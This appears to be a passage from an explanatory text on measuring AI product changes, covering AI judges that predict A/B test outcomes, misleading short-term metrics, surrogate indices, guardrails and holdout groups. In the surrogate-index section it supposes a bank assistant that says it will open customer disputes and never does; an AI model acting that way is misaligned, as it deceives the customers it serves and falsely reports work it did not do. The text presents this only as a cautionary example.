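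An AI judge can sometimes predict commercial results from a written plan. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has an AI system that proposes changes to its shopping recommendations. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an AI judge's overall scores for such proposals and their live results. Given one proposal that improved the main metric and one that worsened it, the judge scored the better one higher 87% of the time. Its score for technical correctness alone was a slightly better predictor than its overall score.

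This is a high correlation for a judge given only a plan and not its effects, but Jiang and colleagues report no margin of error. If the figure came from 30 strategies, the 95% interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.83. The figure is also for expert-style judgements about a recommender system, which may be easier to get right than predictions of how people will respond to a chatbot.

### When they have not

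GitHub's experience shows that a company may be able to conclude little after 20 live tests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared offline scores with live results for 20 versions of Copilot's model, ten from each of two phases of development.

One offline test measured how often a model suggested nothing. In the first phase, developers kept slightly more suggested code from models that held back more often, with rank correlations of 0.24 after 30 seconds and 0.28 after five minutes. In the second phase, they kept slightly less, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.19. The reversal could be real, because the second phase added completing the line a developer is typing, where suggesting nothing may do more harm. But with ten tests, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the reversal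 could just as easily be due to chance.

A test that looked more promising used an AI judge to assess each model's suggestions in situations where a developer had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion. In both phases, developers dismissed fewer suggestions from models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45. But none of the relationships that Gong and colleagues highlight was significant after they adjusted for the number of relationships they had examined.

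On another benchmark, models with higher scores made more suggestions that developers accepted, but also more that they dismissed. The benchmark may partly reward models for interrupting more often, which a team that looked only at acceptances would have missed.

These correlations probably understate what the offline tests can do, because GitHub used such tests to screen models before the live experiments. A score that reliably screens out terrible models may be unable to rank the good ones that remain. Of the 24 models that reached live testing, GitHub released two. To measure how well its score predicts live results, a team would also have to run a small live test of a few low-scoring models, giving some users a version it expects to be worse.

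The travel site Booking.com reported a similar gap in 2019. *150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of the company's paper, explains that a more accurate model didn't necessarily bring in more business. Sometimes there was no more business to gain, or the old and new models agreed so often that few customers saw any difference. If two models agree in 95% of cases, a 10% improvement in the rest is worth only 0.5% overall. Other models drew clicks that didn't lead to bookings.

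Booking.com also tested the effect of speed by deliberately making its pages about 30% slower, and it lost around 0.5% of its conversions (visits that end in a booking). A more accurate model could therefore still lose money if it took longer to answer, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that delay.

A live test of content approved by an AI judge doesn't necessarily test whether the judge's approval predicts how users respond. Netflix uses AI judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a show, and drops any that still fail after three attempts at revision. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week test of the approved explanations on tens of millions of members. Members who saw them watched 0.2% more shows that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to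 play.

The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that having explanations helped slightly, but not whether the judges' approval made any difference. To find out, Netflix would need a third group that saw explanations chosen without the judges, perhaps after a basic check for offensive content. If that group did just as well, the judges might still be worth keeping to prevent embarrassing mistakes, but the company couldn't use their scores to predict what members would watch.

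### How to score 76% without any skill

Some companies now sell AI judges that compare two versions of a web page and predict which will win an A/B test. The sellers often cite accuracy figures of 75% or more, which a judge can reach by always choosing the changed page.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) explains that published catalogues of A/B tests contain mostly winning changes, because companies test changes they expect to work and the consultants who publish the catalogues like to show their successes. In one agency's catalogue, the new page won 257 of 337 decided tests, so always picking the new page is right 76% of the time. In other catalogues, the same rule is right up to about 85% of the time. But Dooskin cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of new designs win at companies with long experience of testing. A judge that always picks the new page could therefore look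 excellent on a catalogue and approve mostly useless changes in practice.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, exposes the trick. It is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge that always picks the new page agrees with the catalogue 76% of the time. Chance would produce the same agreement for such a judge, so its κ is 0. Perfect prediction would give a κ of 1.

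Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such a judge, but the results are mostly unfavorable to it. On 330 tests, the judge's agreement with the recorded winners was low (κ = 0.14). The answer key was also flawed, because 44% of those winners came from tests whose results weren't statistically significant. On the significant tests alone, κ was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Dooskin suspects that the judge's choices and the agency's reflect the same folk wisdom about web design, which would make them agree on doubtful cases. That is plausible, but the difference between 0.14 and 0.11 is far too small to establish it.

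The judge did better when it could decline to answer. On the half of the tests where its repeated votes agreed most, κ rose to 0.31 for significant results. Squoosh then tried a stricter version, which required unanimous votes, on 109 tests it had held back. The judge made 33 calls and got 25 right (76%, κ = −0.10), while always picking the new page would have got 31 right. However, 33 calls are too few to rule out some real skill.

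The judge's consistency did not help identify these errors. On the 31 tests where a separate run had also been unanimous, both runs gave the same answer every time. Fifteen human experts also agreed with each other fairly well but predicted the winners no better than chance. Agreement between repeated runs, or between experts, may only mean that they share the same error, though teams often treat it as evidence that a score is sound.

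### When a better live result is bad news

What people do during a two-week A/B test is still a proxy for lasting benefit, and sometimes it points the wrong way.

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed people very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, according to a 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues, who ran Microsoft's experiments. Both were among the company's main measures of success. They rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked more attractive beside bad results.

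The paper resolves the puzzle by splitting the count:

queries per person = sessions per person × queries per session.

Suppose someone visits Bing ten times a month and makes two queries each time, or 20 in all. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22. If the person later gets fed up and visits only eight times, the total falls to 17.6, but a two-week test may end before that happens. Kohavi and colleagues recommended that a search engine aim for more sessions per person and fewer queries per task. Message counts for an AI assistant should be separated in the same way, into sessions per person and messages per task, because a useless answer also prompts another message.

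Google measured a slower effect in its advertising. Showing more ads on a results page raises revenue at once, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore all of them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% immediately, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click on any ad. Revenue then falls to 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975 of its original level, a 2.5% loss. An ordinary short test would show the 6% gain but miss the later decline.

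Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated habits from immediate reactions by showing two groups of Google users different ads for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. They found that the quality of past ads strongly affected whether people clicked on later ones. Based on these findings, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

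Google's long-term revenue and its users' experience were aligned in this case, but the two can diverge. A company that ran the same experiment on a habit-forming product might find that users had learned to open it more often, and would have no commercial reason to undo that.

### Forecasting long-term effects

Few companies can wait months to decide on each change. In a 2019 paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues described the surrogate index, which forecasts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. Analysts use older data to learn how those measures relate to the outcome. They then use that relationship to forecast the outcome for both groups in a new experiment, and compare the forecasts.

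Suppose Dana's bank wants to predict what share of customers will stay for a year. In its past data, 80% of customers who contacted support again within two weeks stayed, compared with 90% of the rest. If a new assistant cuts the share who contact support again from 20% to 10%, the predicted share who stay rises from 88% to 89%.

The forecast is sound only if the change affects loyalty entirely through repeat contacts, and if the absence of a repeat contact still predicts loyalty as it did before. Suppose the new assistant cut repeat contacts by telling customers it would open disputes and then never opening them. The forecast would still rise by a point, even though some of those customers would leave when the interest charges arrived. Adding more short-term measures helps only if one of them detects the problem in time.

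The method can work well when short-term progress leads to the long-term result. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the programme's effects over nine years.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data from 200 past A/B tests at Netflix, which included 1,098 versions, to forecast each version's effect on day 63. They then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Both led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that were clear successes on day 63, depending on the analysis.

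The lower figures are a better measure of the method's value, because most experiments find no clear effect and those are easy to forecast correctly. If 5% of versions were successes, forecasting "no clear effect" for every version would be right 95% of the time. A company that used Netflix's forecasts would decide seven weeks sooner but pass over roughly a quarter of its good ideas. That may be well worth it if the company has many other ideas waiting to be tested. Day 63 is also fairly early to measure harm that builds slowly, such as a loss of skill or trust.

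A team must also decide which short-term measures to rely on. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose them using past experiments, by estimating how true effects on each measure relate to true effects on the long-term outcome. They found that the best choice depends on the size of the new experiment.

Suppose a bank can track complaints, which are closely related to lasting harm but rare, or repeat contacts, which are less closely related but common. Across product changes, the true effect on lasting harm has a correlation of 0.9 with the true effect on complaints and 0.5 with the true effect on repeat contacts. In a small test, suppose noise has nine times the variance of the real effects for complaints and the same variance as the real effects for repeat contacts. The correlation between a metric's measured effect and the true effect on harm is the original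 correlation times the square root of the share of measured variance that comes from real effects. This is 0.9 × √0.1 = 0.28 for complaints and 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 for repeat contacts. In a test with 100 times as many customers, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.50. The bank should therefore give more weight to repeat contacts in the small test and to complaints in the large one.

A company that uses one fixed target for every experiment loses this advantage. But a formula that changes with each test is harder to explain to staff, and people who dislike a result can also dispute the formula.

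### Guardrails in practice

GitHub's tests show how guardrail metrics can reveal harm that the main target doesn't. When Gong and colleagues replaced two Copilot models with a single new one, suggestions appeared 10.8% faster, which was one of their aims. But developers dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The team then changed how the editor displayed suggestions, for example by stopping ignored ones from reappearing in another form. Compared with the old system, suggestions still appeared 11% faster after these changes, and dismissals fell by 10%.

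The second test found no significant loss of kept code, but a guardrail can pass simply because the test has too little data to detect a loss. The estimated change in code kept after five minutes was −2.4%, with a margin of error of ±6.0%, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 3.6%. Gong and colleagues say they delay a release when the results are too uncertain. A stricter team would decide in advance on the largest loss it could accept, such as 2%, and ship only if the test ruled out anything worse. This takes many more users, because narrowing the margin from 6% to 1% requires a test 36 times as large.

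Adding guardrails also produces more false alarms. With 12 independent metrics and the usual significance threshold, a harmless change has a 26% chance of showing a significant loss on at least one of them. The team can require stronger evidence before it counts a loss on any metric, but it will then miss more real harm. A handful of guardrails is probably better than 50, because people learn to explain away alarms that are often false.

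A guardrail can't catch harm that is too small to detect in any one test. If a company makes 50 changes in a year and each lowers customer retention by 0.1%, every change could pass its own test, but together they would lower retention by about 5%.

### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group can reveal losses that build up over time. The company randomly selects a small share of its users and keeps them on the old version for six months or a year while everyone else gets each change. The difference between the two groups at the end is the combined effect of all the changes, including effects that took months to develop.

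The holdback group has to be fairly large. If a company with a million users holds back 1% of them, and about 80% of users stay for the year, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points. Holding back 5% reduces it to about 0.4 points. That is precise enough to detect the 5% loss, but not the effect of a single typical change. The result also doesn't show which of the 50 changes caused the damage.

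Holdouts have more drawbacks in AI products than in most software. The company has to keep the old model running, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn it. It should also give urgent safety fixes to everyone, so the holdout group can't stay completely unchanged. And if the new version is better, thousands of people go without it for months. The company can limit this harm by ending the holdout early once the benefit is clear, or by choosing a new group each year so that the same people don't always miss out.

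A holdout also measures only what the company records. If the bank compares how often its two groups open the app, a year of data will not reveal how many disputes the assistant failed to open. The data also won't show harm to people who don't use the product, such as the friend who never gets an apology. The comparison also can't detect a problem that was already present when the holdout began, because that problem affects both groups equally.

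The bank can fill part of this gap by following up a random sample of customers from each group and checking their accounts. With 500 customers in each sample, the difference in the share of problems solved would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Samples of that size are too small to judge a new greeting, but they would easily have detected the effect of hiding the "talk to a person" button, which lowered the share solved at the first attempt by 12.5 percentage points.
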